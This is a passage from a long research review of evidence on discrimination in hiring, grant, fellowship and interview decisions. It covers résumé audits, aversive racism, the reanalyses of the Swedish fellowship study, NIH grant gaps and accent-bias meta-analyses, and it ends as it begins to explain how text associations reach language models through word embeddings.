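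These tests are some evidence against the idea that employers respond to the social standing of particular names, but they can't rule out that employers assume any Black applicant is poorer. If employers do assume this, class would be part of the reason for the gap, but they would still be treating people differently because of race.

### The problem of unseen qualities

In the early 1990s, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised audits in which pairs of trained actors applied for jobs in person. Actors can never match perfectly, and they know what the study is for. Studies that use résumés avoid both problems, but they are still open to another part of the criticism, that employers care about qualities a résumé doesn't show and may think these vary more in one group than in another.

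Suppose an employer wants people whose ability is at least 70 on some scale, and applicants with the same résumé average 60 in both group A and group B. If the standard deviation of ability is 10 in group A and 5 in group B, 16% of group A will reach 70 but only 2% of group B. An employer who knew this would prefer group A, although the averages are equal. If better résumés raised both averages to 80, then 84% of group A and 98% of group B would reach 70, and the employer would prefer group B. The size and even the direction of a callback gap can therefore depend on how good the researchers made the résumés. The employer would still be treating people differently by group, but the experiment would misrepresent how employers rate the groups on average.

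In 2012 the economist David Neumark proposed a way to correct for unseen qualities varying more in one group than in another. It works only if the researchers sent résumés of varying quality. A better résumé should change the callback rate less in the group with more variation. Researchers can therefore compare how strongly callbacks respond to résumé quality in each group, estimate the difference in variation, and remove its effect.

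In Boston and Chicago, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Under Neumark's method, the smaller gain for Black names suggests that employers saw more variation among Black applicants. Since few applicants of either race got a callback, more variation should have helped Black applicants, as it helped group A when the résumés suggested 60. The corrected estimate of discrimination was therefore larger than the original.

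Other experiments held up less well. When Neumark and Judith Rich applied the correction to the studies that had enough information for it, just over half of the estimates for hiring shrank to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed direction. This is a strong reason not to take every published gap at face value. But the correction also makes estimates less precise, so a loss of significance does not show that nobody discriminated. It also assumes that employers value the same credentials equally in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that they might not, because busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name and never learn how good the résumé is.

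### From a callback to a job

Invented applicants cannot turn up for an interview, so most correspondence experiments end with the callback and cannot show whether discrimination shrinks or continues once employers meet applicants and learn more about them. In *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) examined experiments that followed applicants past the callback and found a larger racial gap in job offers than in callbacks. A callback gap may therefore understate the effect on who gets hired. However, the evidence on offers comes from in-person audits, which have the weaknesses that Heckman and Siegelman described.

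The experiments also mostly cover jobs that accept applications from strangers, but many people find work through someone they know. Applicants with distinctively Black names may also have different experiences from Black applicants called Emily or Greg.

### Why did the employer not call?

Correspondence tests have shown that discrimination exists, but *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* notes that they have been less good at explaining it. To find out why it happens, researchers have looked at where the gaps are largest. If employers were using race to guess at missing information, the gap should be narrower for stronger résumés, which leave less to guess. In Boston and Chicago it was wider, at 4.1 percentage points for stronger résumés compared with 2.3 for weaker ones. This counts against the simplest statistical explanation, though not against a version in which employers trust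 the same credentials less when a Black applicant has them.

If employers were giving in to customers' prejudices, gaps should be larger in jobs that involve customers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no such pattern. Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in customer-facing industries, but the kind of job made little difference within a company. They suggest that company culture and hiring practices may differ between industries, and that the patterns could reflect official practices or the implicit biases of the people who hire.

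In *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) linked the results of North American experiments to stereotypes about different groups' warmth and competence. This suggests that stereotypes influence callbacks, but employers could apply them deliberately or without noticing.

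## What happens when committees judge scholarships, grants and academic candidates?

Scholarship and grant committees usually read more about each candidate than a recruiter sorting résumés does, and their members may have to defend their scores to one another. Both conditions could reduce bias. But according to the theory of aversive racism, which the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio set out in 1986, bias can still appear when a candidate's merits don't make the decision clear.

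### Bias where merit is ambiguous

The theory describes white Americans who sincerely believe in racial equality but also have negative feelings about Black people that they don't admit to themselves. If a Black candidate is clearly qualified, they avoid rejecting her because it would look like racism even to them. If she is borderline, they can reject her for some other reason, such as an unfocused essay, and still think of themselves as fair.

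Dovidio and Gaertner (2000) tested for racial bias in hiring recommendations by white students at one US college in 1989 and 1999. Each student read about an applicant for a selective campus job and decided whether to recommend hiring them. The researchers varied the applicant's race and made the qualifications strong, weak or in between. Students treated Black and white applicants alike when the qualifications were clearly strong or weak. When the qualifications were in between, students recommended 76% of white applicants but only 45% of Black ones. Self-reported prejudice fell over the decade, but this pattern hardly changed.

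The equal treatment of strong applicants supports the theory, but the equal treatment of weak ones is poor evidence either way. A simpler explanation could be that students marked all Black applicants down by the same amount, which would barely show among weak applicants because nearly everyone rejects them anyway. If students' impressions of applicants follow a normal distribution, a penalty of about 0.8 standard deviations would produce the fall from 76% to 45%. The same penalty would cut a recommendation rate of 90% to about 67%, which would be easy to notice, but it would cut a rate of 10% to about 2%, which would not. The experiment also had fewer than 200 participants, so all these rates are imprecise.

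Dovidio and Gaertner later reported a similar pattern among human resources professionals in Puerto Rico. The Canadian experiment by Son Hing and colleagues also fits this pattern, since judges preferred white candidates to Asian ones with identical credentials when those credentials were moderate, but not when they were exceptionally strong.

Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) studied how people justify such decisions to themselves. White students judged applicants for college admission, some of whom had good school grades but modest test scores, or the reverse. More prejudiced students gave more weight to whichever credential was weaker for the Black applicant, treating test scores as the better guide to success at college if the scores were lower, and grades if the grades were lower. Each decision would seem reasonable by itself, and the inconsistency shows up only when decisions about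 different applicants are compared.

This result fits the theory less well than it first seems to. The researchers identified the more prejudiced students with a questionnaire about racial attitudes, so these students had reported at least some of their prejudice. They may not have noticed that they were changing their standards, but they were not simply people who believed they were unbiased.

Other evidence conflicts with the theory. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback gap was wider for stronger résumés, even though employers should have had less excuse to discriminate. Those employers called back so few people that even a strong résumé may not have made the decision obvious. The honour-society experiments are harder to explain this way, because participants favoured Black candidates overall. Ambiguity gives people room to act on a preference, but that preference need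 not always favour the same group.

### Included but still disadvantaged

Bias that appears only in defensible decisions is hard to notice. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues (2016) argue in *Included but invisible?* that well-meant appeals to a shared identity can make it even harder to notice. When a university encourages its students to see themselves as one community, different groups may feel better about each other but also pay less attention to inequalities between them. Minority students can then lose out without anyone seeing a problem to correct, even though they are formally full members of the community.

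Tamar Saguy and colleagues (2009) divided people into two groups and let one group decide how to share out extra course credits. Beforehand, members of the two groups talked to each other about either what they had in common or how they differed. Talking about what they had in common led the less powerful group to expect a fairer share, but the powerful group was just as biased in dividing the credits as it was after talking about differences.

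Banfield and Dovidio (2013) had white Americans read about a Black candidate who did not get a job. Reminding participants of a shared American identity made them see less bias and feel less willing to protest when the discrimination in the story was subtle. The reminder had no such effect when the discrimination was blatant, and if anything made them somewhat more willing to protest.

Kumar and colleagues rely on this article for the effect of subtle bias on scholarship reviews. It reviews research on group identity and the effects of emphasizing it. Its abstract discusses subtle bias, discrimination and policy, but not scholarships. The closest evidence from this research group comes from experiments on selection for a campus job and college admission, in which nobody was really hired or admitted. The article is a reasonable source for the claim that bias can be subtle and easily overlooked,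 but at best an indirect one for the claim that such bias changes who wins a scholarship. Real awards are better evidence for that.

### The Swedish fellowships

If ambiguity does encourage bias, research funding is a good place to look for it. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that two reviewers' scores for the same grant proposal often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to reviewers weighing originality, feasibility and the applicant's record differently, the kind of freedom Hodson's students used.

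The best-known study of real awards, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), examined 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council refused to release the reviewers' scores, so Wennerås and Wold went to court and won. Sixteen of the 62 men received fellowships (26%), compared with four of the 52 women (8%).

Five reviewers each gave every applicant three scores from 0 to 4, for scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores and averaged the five products. Women averaged between 0.13 and 0.25 points lower on each score, and multiplying the scores widened the gap, so the final averages were 13.8 for women and 17.0 for men.

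The men might simply have been better scientists. To check, Wennerås and Wold added up the impact factors of the journals in which each applicant had published. An impact factor is roughly the number of times other researchers cite an average paper in that journal in a year. They then estimated how competence scores depended on these impact points and on other facts about the applicant. Leaving out the smaller terms, the result was:

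competence score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 if male + 0.22 if linked to a committee member

A woman needed about 64 more impact points than a man (0.21 / 0.0033) to make up the 0.21 points. That is the equivalent of three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 points. Wennerås and Wold concluded that a woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score. Their margin of error runs from 35 to 93 extra points, which means about 1.9 to 3.3 times as productive.

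The famous multiple is large mainly because reviewers' scores barely depended on productivity. The average applicant's whole publication record added only about 0.13 points, so closing a modest gap in scores would take a great many papers. The same finding can be stated as a penalty of 0.21 points on a four-point scale, which sounds much less dramatic but could still decide who won.

The effect of personal connections was about as large. Applicants linked to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex and productivity, even though the council did not let that member score them. The remaining reviewers seem to have been generous to a colleague's associates. Like the manager who gave Sylvia the higher rating, they need not have had anything against the other candidates. Alternatively, people from well-connected laboratories may have been better in ways that publication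 counts miss.

Ulf Sandström, a Swedish researcher who studies how funders evaluate science, later re-examined the council's archived records. His paper, *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, reports that the original calculations can be reproduced, but that the gender effect largely disappears after accounting for differences between committees and fields. Wennerås and Wold had allowed for some committees being stricter than others, but they gave an impact point the same value in every field, although researchers in preclinical fields published often in international journals and those in some other fields did not.

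This could matter because 62% of the women had first degrees in science, compared with 38% of the men, who more often had medical degrees. If more women worked in fields where impact points were easy to collect, a woman would have had a higher total than a man when both were equally good by the standards of their own fields. Reviewers who scored them equally would then have seemed biased against her.

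The reanalysis does not settle the question either. In an earlier description of his data, in *Reproducibility*, Sandström (2024) wrote that men were at a disadvantage after such adjustments and after errors in the original data were corrected. A sample of 114 people is too small to give a good estimate of an effect that ranges from strongly favouring men to roughly zero or the reverse, depending on the adjustments. In 2008, Sandström and Martin Hällsten studied later applications to the same council, using measures adjusted for field. They found that women received scores about 10% higher than comparable men, and that applicants with a link to a reviewer got a bonus of about 15%. The Swedish evidence that reviewers favour their associates has held up better than the evidence that they favour men.

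Two studies at the Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, instead reported bias in favour of men. Holst and Hägg (2017), in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, set out to update the 1997 study and reported a bias in favour of European men. *Gender Bias Impacts Top-Merited Candidates* compared external reviewers' scores with applicants' publication records and found that reviewers rewarded extra productivity more in men than in women. That would make the gap between men's and women's scores widest among the strongest applicants, the opposite of what happened in Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment.

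### Grants in other countries

Pooling many competitions gives a steadier estimate. *Gender differences in grant peer review*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues, combined 21 studies and found that men's odds of getting funded were about 7% higher than women's. If 25% of women were funded, about 26.3% of men would be. When Herbert Marsh and colleagues reanalysed this research in 2009 with a larger data set and a different statistical model, they found no gender difference for grant proposals but a small one favouring men for fellowships. Fellowships are more like scholarships than grants are, because reviewers choose a person as well as a project.

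Gaps can also appear among weaker applications. *Past Performance as Predictor of Successful Grant Applications* (2009) found in one research council's records that reviewers judged 58% of women's applications "not fundable", compared with 49% of men's. There was no significant gender difference in the higher categories. These percentages don't adjust for the quality of the applications, so they don't show what caused the gap.

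The largest disparity found in this research is racial. Donna Ginther and colleagues (2011) analysed more than 83,000 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research. The NIH funded about 29% of applications from white scientists and 16% of those from Black scientists. After the researchers accounted for education, training, employer, previous awards and publications, a gap of about ten percentage points remained.

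Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) tested whether the applicant's name could explain this gap. They took 48 real NIH proposals and made four versions of each, with names suggesting a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals, as they would in the first stage of a real competition. The names made little or no difference to the scores, and the experiment was precise enough to show that any average bias was very small.

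These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ginther's team compared the real careers of Black and white scientists. Mentors, colleagues, money for preliminary experiments and choice of subject can all affect an application before any reviewer sees it, and adjusting for publications captures only part of their effect. Travis Hoppe and colleagues (2019) found that Black applicants more often proposed research on topics with low funding rates, such as the health of communities, and that topic choice accounted for over 20% of the gap. Bias in what reviewers think is important could be one reason those topics do badly.

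Forscher's experiment removed these differences by attaching different names to the same proposal. It also removed anything reviewers might know or have heard about a real scientist, and it left out both the reviewers' discussion meeting and the agency's final decision. The experiment is strong evidence against an effect of names on first-round scores, but weaker evidence that the whole process is fair.

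Changes to Canada's health research funding let researchers compare how reviewers judge scientists with how they judge projects. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research began to replace its traditional grants with two programmes, one in which reviewers focused on the proposed science and one in which they focused on the calibre of the scientist. Holly Witteman and colleagues (2019) examined almost 24,000 applications. After adjusting for age and field, they found that men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's under the traditional system and in the science-centred programme, but 4.0 points higher in the programme that judged the scientist. Only about 16% of all applications succeeded, so a four-point gap is large.

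This suggests that women lose more when reviewers judge the person. But scientists chose which programme to apply to, and the analysis did not adjust for their publication records. If men had more publications than women of the same age, even reviewers who counted publications accurately would have produced a larger gap in the second programme. The records could reflect earlier bias, as in the systemic discrimination Bohren and colleagues describe, but the reviewers would not have added to it.

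### Professors choosing students and colleagues

Experiments on academic hiring have produced the sharpest disagreement. Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) sent 127 science professors at US universities the same application for a job as a laboratory manager, under the name "John" or "Jennifer". The professors, who believed they were evaluating a real student, rated John as more competent and hireable. On average, they suggested a starting salary of about $30,200 for him and $26,500 for her. Female professors showed the same preference as male ones.

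Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci (2015) asked professors across the United States to rank three finalists for a tenure-track job in biology, engineering, economics or psychology. Two, a man and a woman, were equally excellent, and the third was slightly weaker. Professors preferred the woman by about two to one, except for male economists, who showed no significant preference.

The candidates in the two experiments differed in quality. Moss-Racusin's team made the student promising but not outstanding, while Williams and Ceci described finalists whom colleagues had rated as superb. If the theory of aversive racism also applies to gender, it would explain why professors did not penalise the woman in the second experiment, but not why they preferred her. A wish to correct the shortage of women in some fields might explain that preference, particularly for permanent posts, because departments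 discuss the shortage far more when filling those than when filling laboratory jobs.

Another difference is that most of Williams and Ceci's professors compared a man and a woman. They could have guessed the purpose of the study and chosen the woman to look fair. To test this, the researchers had a small group of engineering professors rate just one candidate each. Those who saw the woman still gave higher ratings than those who saw the man. However, all the participants were judging written summaries of imaginary people, and it is easier to say you would hire someone than to persuade a department to do it.

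Sample size may explain more than either difference. An experiment needs about 63 people judging each version of an application to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of half a standard deviation, and Moss-Racusin's team had roughly that many. For a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, it needs about 1,570 per version. When a small experiment does find a significant gap, its estimate is likely to be too large, because a smaller one would not have reached significance. Nathan Honeycutt, Lee Jussim and colleagues later repeated the "John" and "Jennifer" experiment with much larger samples and a plan registered in advance. They did not find the bias against women. If anything, professors slightly favoured women.

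Professors may still behave differently when they don't know that anyone is studying them. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2012) emailed 6,548 US professors, posing as students who wanted to discuss doing a doctorate. When the emails asked for a meeting in a week's time, professors agreed to meet white men 26% more often than they agreed to meet women and people from ethnic minorities. The difference almost vanished when the emails asked for a meeting the same day. This is surprising if haste causes implicit bias, since a same-day request leaves less time to think. Milkman's team suggests that people asked to meet the same day mainly consider whether they are free, while those asked about next week consider whether the meeting is worthwhile, which leaves more room for stereotypes.

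Professors don't usually record these replies, and no committee reviews them. A student who never gets a meeting may never apply, so a study of applications could find equal treatment even if unequal replies had already kept some students from applying.

In 2023, Ceci and Williams published a joint review with the economist Shulamit Kahn, who had disagreed with them about how much bias women in science face. They agreed on standards of evidence in advance and reviewed research from 2000 to 2020, mainly on academics in tenure-track jobs. They concluded that women and men did about equally well in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and that women had an advantage in hiring. But they also found bias against women in teaching evaluations, and a pay gap smaller than people often suppose.

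The review deserves more weight than any single experiment on gender because the researchers who wrote it had to convince someone who disagreed. It covers gender but not race, and the large racial gap Ginther found remains only partly explained. Its averages also combine fields, stages and kinds of decision whose results may differ, as those of the Canadian programmes did. A large penalty for being a woman looks unlikely in the typical grant competition or academic appointment of recent years. A small penalty is harder to rule out in some competitions, especially those that reward personal promise.

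### What a small bias does in a selective competition

Whether a small bias matters depends partly on what share of candidates win. Suppose two groups have the same normal distribution of scores, and reviewers lower one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in any one application. The table shows each group's chance of success if the pass mark stays the same.

| Pass mark set to select | Unaffected group | Group marked down | Ratio |
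|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Top fifth | 20% | 17.3% | 0.87 |
| Top 5% | 5% | 4.05% | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

With a pass mark at the top 5%, the group loses about a fifth of its awards, which brings it almost to the four-fifths threshold that US courts use for adverse impact. The share lost grows as the pass mark rises because scores thin out quickly towards the top of a normal distribution, so a larger share of those who pass do so only narrowly.

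The number of people affected, however, falls as selection gets stricter. Out of 1,000 applicants from the group, 40 lose a place because of the penalty when half succeed, but only nine or ten do when 5% succeed.

Selective competitions also create the ambiguity that aversive racism depends on. In Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment, a strong applicant was obviously worth recommending, and nobody had to reject one strong applicant to choose another. A scholarship panel with one award for every 20 applicants has to reject many excellent ones. The reviewers may agree that all the excellent applicants deserve to win but have no clear reason to prefer one over another.

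Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3 and every reviewer marks the group down by 0.1 standard deviations. Averaging five reviewers' scores cancels much of their random disagreement, so the averages spread only about two-thirds as widely as one reviewer's scores, but the shared penalty remains. It now amounts to 0.15 standard deviations of the averaged score, and a group member's chance of reaching the top 5% falls to about 3.6%. If some reviewers favoured the group and others disfavoured it, averaging would cancel their biases too.

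## How does bias enter a job interview?

In an interview, unlike in a written application, the candidate is still producing the evidence while the interviewer judges it, and the interviewer's behaviour can affect how well the candidate performs. The interviewer also hears the candidate's voice, sees their face and finds out whether the conversation flows, none of which is in the written application. Many scholarship panels interview their finalists, so the same influences can affect who wins a scholarship.

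### An accent and a name

Kumar and colleagues rely on a single experiment for the effect of subtle bias on job interviews. *Implicit sources of bias in employment interview judgments and decisions* (Segrest Purkiss, Perrewé and colleagues, 2006) tested two cues to a candidate's ethnicity, his name and his accent. Participants acted as interviewers in a simulated interview with a candidate who had either a Hispanic or an Anglicised name and spoke either with or without a foreign accent.

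Participants judged the candidate least favourably when he had both the Hispanic name and the accent. The two cues interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. For example, if the name alone and the accent alone each lowered his rating by one point, the two together would lower it by more than two.

Nguyen and Wellman (2024) report in *Prototypically American* that the same accented candidate got better ratings with an Anglicised name than with a Hispanic one. Difficulty in understanding him cannot explain this, because his speech was equally clear under both names. The name may have changed what participants took the accent to mean.

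The researchers also measured participants' "modern ethnicity bias", which people express more through political opinions than through open dislike. *Rater error bias training in the employment interview and racioethnicity biased perceptions*, a related experiment by the same lead researcher, Segrest, used such a measure. It asked students how far they agreed, for example, that Hispanics are taking too many jobs from non-minorities. In the 2006 experiment, participants with more of this bias judged applicants less favourably, and these judgements affected their hiring decisions.

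The 2006 experiment shows that cues to ethnicity changed people's judgements, but not whether they intended this or noticed it. Some may have marked the candidate down knowingly, so the experiment does not show that the bias was implicit in the sense used here, despite its title. The questionnaire doesn't establish whether they did, because, like the one in Hodson's experiment, it records opinions that people are willing to state, and so measures something closer to explicit bias.

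A simulated interview also leaves out much of a real one. Nobody is hired, and the people judging will never have to work with the candidate or explain their choice to a colleague. In Segrest's later experiment, 212 students watched a recorded interview with "Miguel Fernandez" or "Michael Fredrickson", so they could not ask him questions or put him at ease. Segrest notes that students may be less prejudiced than managers, but that managers may know more about discrimination and take more care to avoid it.

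Other experiments have not found the same interaction. In a 2013 study by Laura Huang and colleagues, which Nguyen and Wellman describe, a foreign accent reduced a candidate's chances whether he was white or Asian. Nguyen and Wellman showed 375 white American adults the same CV with a photograph of a white, Black or Asian man, and played a recording with either a standard American or a foreign accent. Participants saw the accented speakers as less American and were less willing to hire them, but the accent had less effect or none for the Asian candidate. The accent therefore hurt the white candidate, who had no second cue to ethnicity.

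The three foreign accents in this experiment came from different speakers, so differences between their voices could be mistaken for effects of race. The researchers also dropped 241 of the 616 people they recruited, mostly for failing checks on whether they had paid attention and noticed the candidate's race and accent. Still, the evidence for an accent penalty is more consistent across studies than the evidence on how it combines with ethnicity.

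### How large is the accent penalty?

*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) pooled 27 studies with 4,576 participants. Candidates with a standard accent, the kind a national newsreader might have, scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on hireability than equally qualified candidates with other accents. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a candidate with a standard accent would outscore an equally qualified one with another accent about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if accent made no difference.

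The size of the bias was related to how participants rated the candidates' social status, including their intelligence and competence, but not to how easy participants found them to understand. An employer might reasonably worry that colleagues or customers will struggle to understand someone. However, Jessica Spence suggests in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people may give communication as the reason for a decision that comes from prejudice. Hodson's students did something similar when they gave more weight to whichever credential was weaker for the Black applicant.

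Communication may still be part of the explanation. Spence and colleagues found a stronger bias for jobs that involve a lot of communication. Timming found that applicants with some foreign accents, including Indian ones, got higher ratings for jobs without customer contact. These patterns could reflect a concern about whether applicants will be understood, a wish to satisfy prejudiced customers, or both.

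The two explanations may also overlap. Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026), in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, analysed employability ratings by 192 listeners. How easy a speaker was to understand affected the ratings to different degrees, depending on what listeners believed about people with accents. Two interviewers might find a candidate's sentence equally hard to follow, but only one might give the candidate a lower rating because of it.

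A larger review, *A Meta‐Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same average penalty but reached a different conclusion about when the penalty grows.

| | Spence and colleagues | Maindidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty, in standard deviations | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Larger for women? | Yes | Yes |
| Larger for foreign than for regional accents? | Yes | No significant difference |
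| Larger for jobs that need more speaking? | Yes | No significant difference |
| Related to how easy candidates were to understand? | No | No |

The two reviews probably include many of the same experiments, so their similar averages are less reassuring than they look. The finding about gender has some separate support from an Australian experiment, *Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia* (2025). A speaker's linguistic background made no difference to how employable men seemed, but among women, listeners rated Anglo speakers highest and Russian speakers lowest. Spence suggests that people expect women to be good communicators and so hold an accent against them more.

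Published averages may also be too high if researchers often leave null results unpublished. Roessel, Schoel and Stahlberg (2020), in *Modern Notions of Accent-ism*, report seven unpublished German studies of their own, with 787 participants in total. Apart from one comparison within a subgroup, participants did not rate speakers with foreign accents significantly lower than native speakers. Overall, they rated the accented speakers slightly higher, if anything.

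In IATs that use recorded speech, people still tend to associate foreign accents with negative words, so Roessel and colleagues don't conclude that accents no longer matter. They suggest that most people want to be fair, so they correct for a negative first reaction when they have time to think. In an American mock trial by Andrew Pantos and Andrew Perkins, participants with a stronger bias on the IAT were more favourable to the foreign speaker in their considered judgements. This is the opposite of what one would expect if IAT scores simply predicted discrimination.

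### Why British lawyers ignored accents

In the most realistic test of such self-control, *Accent Bias in Britain*, Levon, Sharma and colleagues (2020) worked with lawyers to write short answers to typical interview questions for trainees at law firms. Ten young men, two for each of five accents, recorded the answers. The accents included Received Pronunciation, the traditional accent of the upper and upper-middle classes, and two working-class accents from the south-east, Estuary English and Multicultural London English.

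In a sample of 1,062 members of the public, listeners over 40 rated the two working-class southern accents lower than the others, but younger listeners did not. Answers that showed legal knowledge were rated higher in every accent, though older listeners in the south of England still rated those two accents lower.

The researchers then gave the exercise to 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters at leading firms. This time, some answers were slightly better than others, so participants could not hide a bias by giving everyone a high mark. The participants distinguished the better answers from the worse ones regardless of accent, and their ratings closely matched those of other lawyers who had only read the answers. When judging expertise, the participants showed no significant preference for Received Pronunciation.

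The British result does not necessarily contradict the reviews, because we would expect little bias from Spence's findings under the conditions tested. All the speakers were men and native speakers of English, and Spence found no penalty for men or for regional accents. The result therefore cannot show that the same lawyers would ignore a foreign accent or a woman's accent.

The lawyers also had a better basis for judgment than accent, because they knew what a good answer to a legal question sounds like. Many participants in other experiments hear only a general speech about someone's suitability for a job, and Nguyen and Wellman deliberately made their candidate's qualifications ambiguous. The theory of aversive racism predicts that bias grows when merit is unclear. If so, experts scoring specific answers should show less bias.

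Professional status alone may not reduce bias. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) reports that a review of 22 studies found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than other people. The lawyers may have done well because of their legal knowledge, or because they knew that researchers were watching. Accent Bias in Britain's *Results* mentions being observed as one of the conditions under which people showed less bias.

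With only 61 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small average bias. By a wide margin, the lowest individual ratings for good answers went to speakers with the two working-class southern accents. Levon and colleagues think this might indicate "pockets of strong bias". A few strongly biased interviewers would hardly change the average, but a candidate who met one could be rejected because of their accent.

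Not every interviewer would want to ignore accents. Levon and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which 76% of employers admitted to discriminating by accent. Accent is not itself a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act. Employers who knowingly prefer certain accents have an explicit bias, and awareness training would not necessarily change their minds.

### When the interviewer changes the performance

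In *Methods for the study of accent bias and access to elite professions*, Sharma, Levon and colleagues explain that they used recordings instead of live interviews because researchers cannot keep a speaker's pace, volume and hesitation the same in a real conversation. Recordings make the comparison fair, but they also remove one way bias could affect an interview. An interviewer who interrupts, looks away or rarely smiles may make a candidate less confident, and the candidate may then give worse answers.

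*The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974) reports two experiments on interviews. In the first, 15 white male students at Princeton interviewed Black and white applicants for a place on a team. The applicants were teenagers whom the researchers had trained to behave alike. The interviewers sat farther from the Black applicants, stumbled over their words about 50% more often with them, and ended those interviews sooner, after an average of 9.4 minutes compared with 12.8 for the white applicants.

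In the second step, 30 white students were now the applicants. Trained interviewers treated half of them the way the first interviewers had treated Black applicants and half the way they had treated white ones. Judges who did not know about the two styles gave lower performance ratings to the applicants who had been treated more coldly. These applicants also sat farther from the interviewer and thought the interviewer less friendly and less competent. Since every applicant in this step was white, race could not explain the difference in performance.

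Together the experiments describe a self-fulfilling prophecy. An interviewer who expects a candidate to be weak behaves more coldly, and the candidate then performs worse. Even an accurate score for the answers would reflect the bias, because the interviewer helped to make the answers worse. This could limit the benefit of a structured interview, which fixes the questions and the scoring but not necessarily the interviewer's tone.

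The evidence for this is thin. With 15 applicants per group, the second experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and a significant result from such a small sample probably overstates the effect. Word and colleagues also did not observe the whole process in one experiment, so they did not show that Black applicants performed worse because of how ordinary white interviewers treated them. The interviewers were students at one university half a century ago, and the gap in their behaviour may be a different size among employers today.

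People may not notice that they are being cold. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) proposed that when white and Black people talk to each other, they see the white person's attitudes and behaviour very differently. In their experiment, white participants' stated racial attitudes predicted how friendly their words were, while a timed measure of their associations predicted how friendly their manner seemed. A white interviewer could therefore remember using friendly words while a Black candidate remembers a lack of warmth. This comes closer to implicit bias than the accent experiments do, although the participants were holding a conversation rather than choosing whom to hire.

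Michelle Hebl and colleagues (2002) found a similar split between formal and personal treatment in a field experiment. Applicants asked about jobs at shops in Texas while wearing a cap that said either "Gay and Proud" or "Texan and Proud". Employers treated the two groups about equally in formal ways, such as letting them apply and calling them back. But they spoke less to the applicants who appeared to be gay, ended the conversations sooner and came across as more negative.

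The equal callbacks are the weaker half of this result, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest gap. The applicants also made only brief enquiries in shops, so a cold manner had much less time to affect their performance than it would in a 40-minute interview.

### Similarity and cultural fit

Interviewers may also warm to a candidate who resembles them, and give that person an easier conversation and a higher score. Greg Sears and Patricia Rowe (2003) studied this "similar-to-me" effect and found evidence that interviewers judged applicants more favourably when the two had similar levels of conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable.

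Conscientiousness is useful in most jobs, so an interviewer who prefers a conscientious applicant may simply be choosing well. The similarity effect is harder to defend when a disorganised interviewer likes an applicant for being disorganised too. To separate the effect of similarity from that of the trait itself, researchers have to compare how different interviewers rate the same applicants. If all the interviewers prefer the organised applicant, the trait explains the preference, but if the preference depends on how organised the interviewer is, similarity explains it.

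Interviewers can give a lot of weight to how similar a candidate is to them. Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, observed recruitment at one firm, and found that employers wanted candidates with tastes and manners like their own. More than half of the evaluators called cultural fit the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical ability and communication skills. Some judged fit by imagining being stuck at an airport with the candidate.

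Employers have some reason to hire for fit. Colleagues who work long hours together need to get on, and a client may care whether an adviser is good company. A 2005 meta-analysis by Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of about .44 between people's fit with their organisation and their job satisfaction. People who fitted well were also less likely to want to leave. But the correlation between fit and overall job performance was only about .07. An employer might reasonably hire for fit to keep staff longer, but has much less reason to use it to predict who will do the work best.

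What the interviewer and candidate have in common also matters. A shared commitment to careful work is different from a shared love of skiing, which costs money and is more common in some social classes than in others. Sharma and colleagues cite research for Britain's Social Mobility Commission that found qualified working-class candidates often lost out on jobs in law, medicine and finance because of informal "poshness tests", including how they spoke.

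Interviewers who choose for fit may not notice how much easier it is to get on with candidates who went to the same kind of school as they did.

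## Can a language model be implicitly biased?

Interviewers can warm to candidates who went to the same school as they did. A language model has no such background, but it could still treat candidates differently because of associations in its training text, even if its answers to direct questions about prejudice show no bias. Some researchers call this implicit bias, while others think the term makes models sound too much like human minds.

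### How associations get from text into a model

Before today's chatbots, programmers often represented words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program calculates from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. "Doctor" and "nurse" get similar lists because both often appear near words such as "hospital". Programmers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

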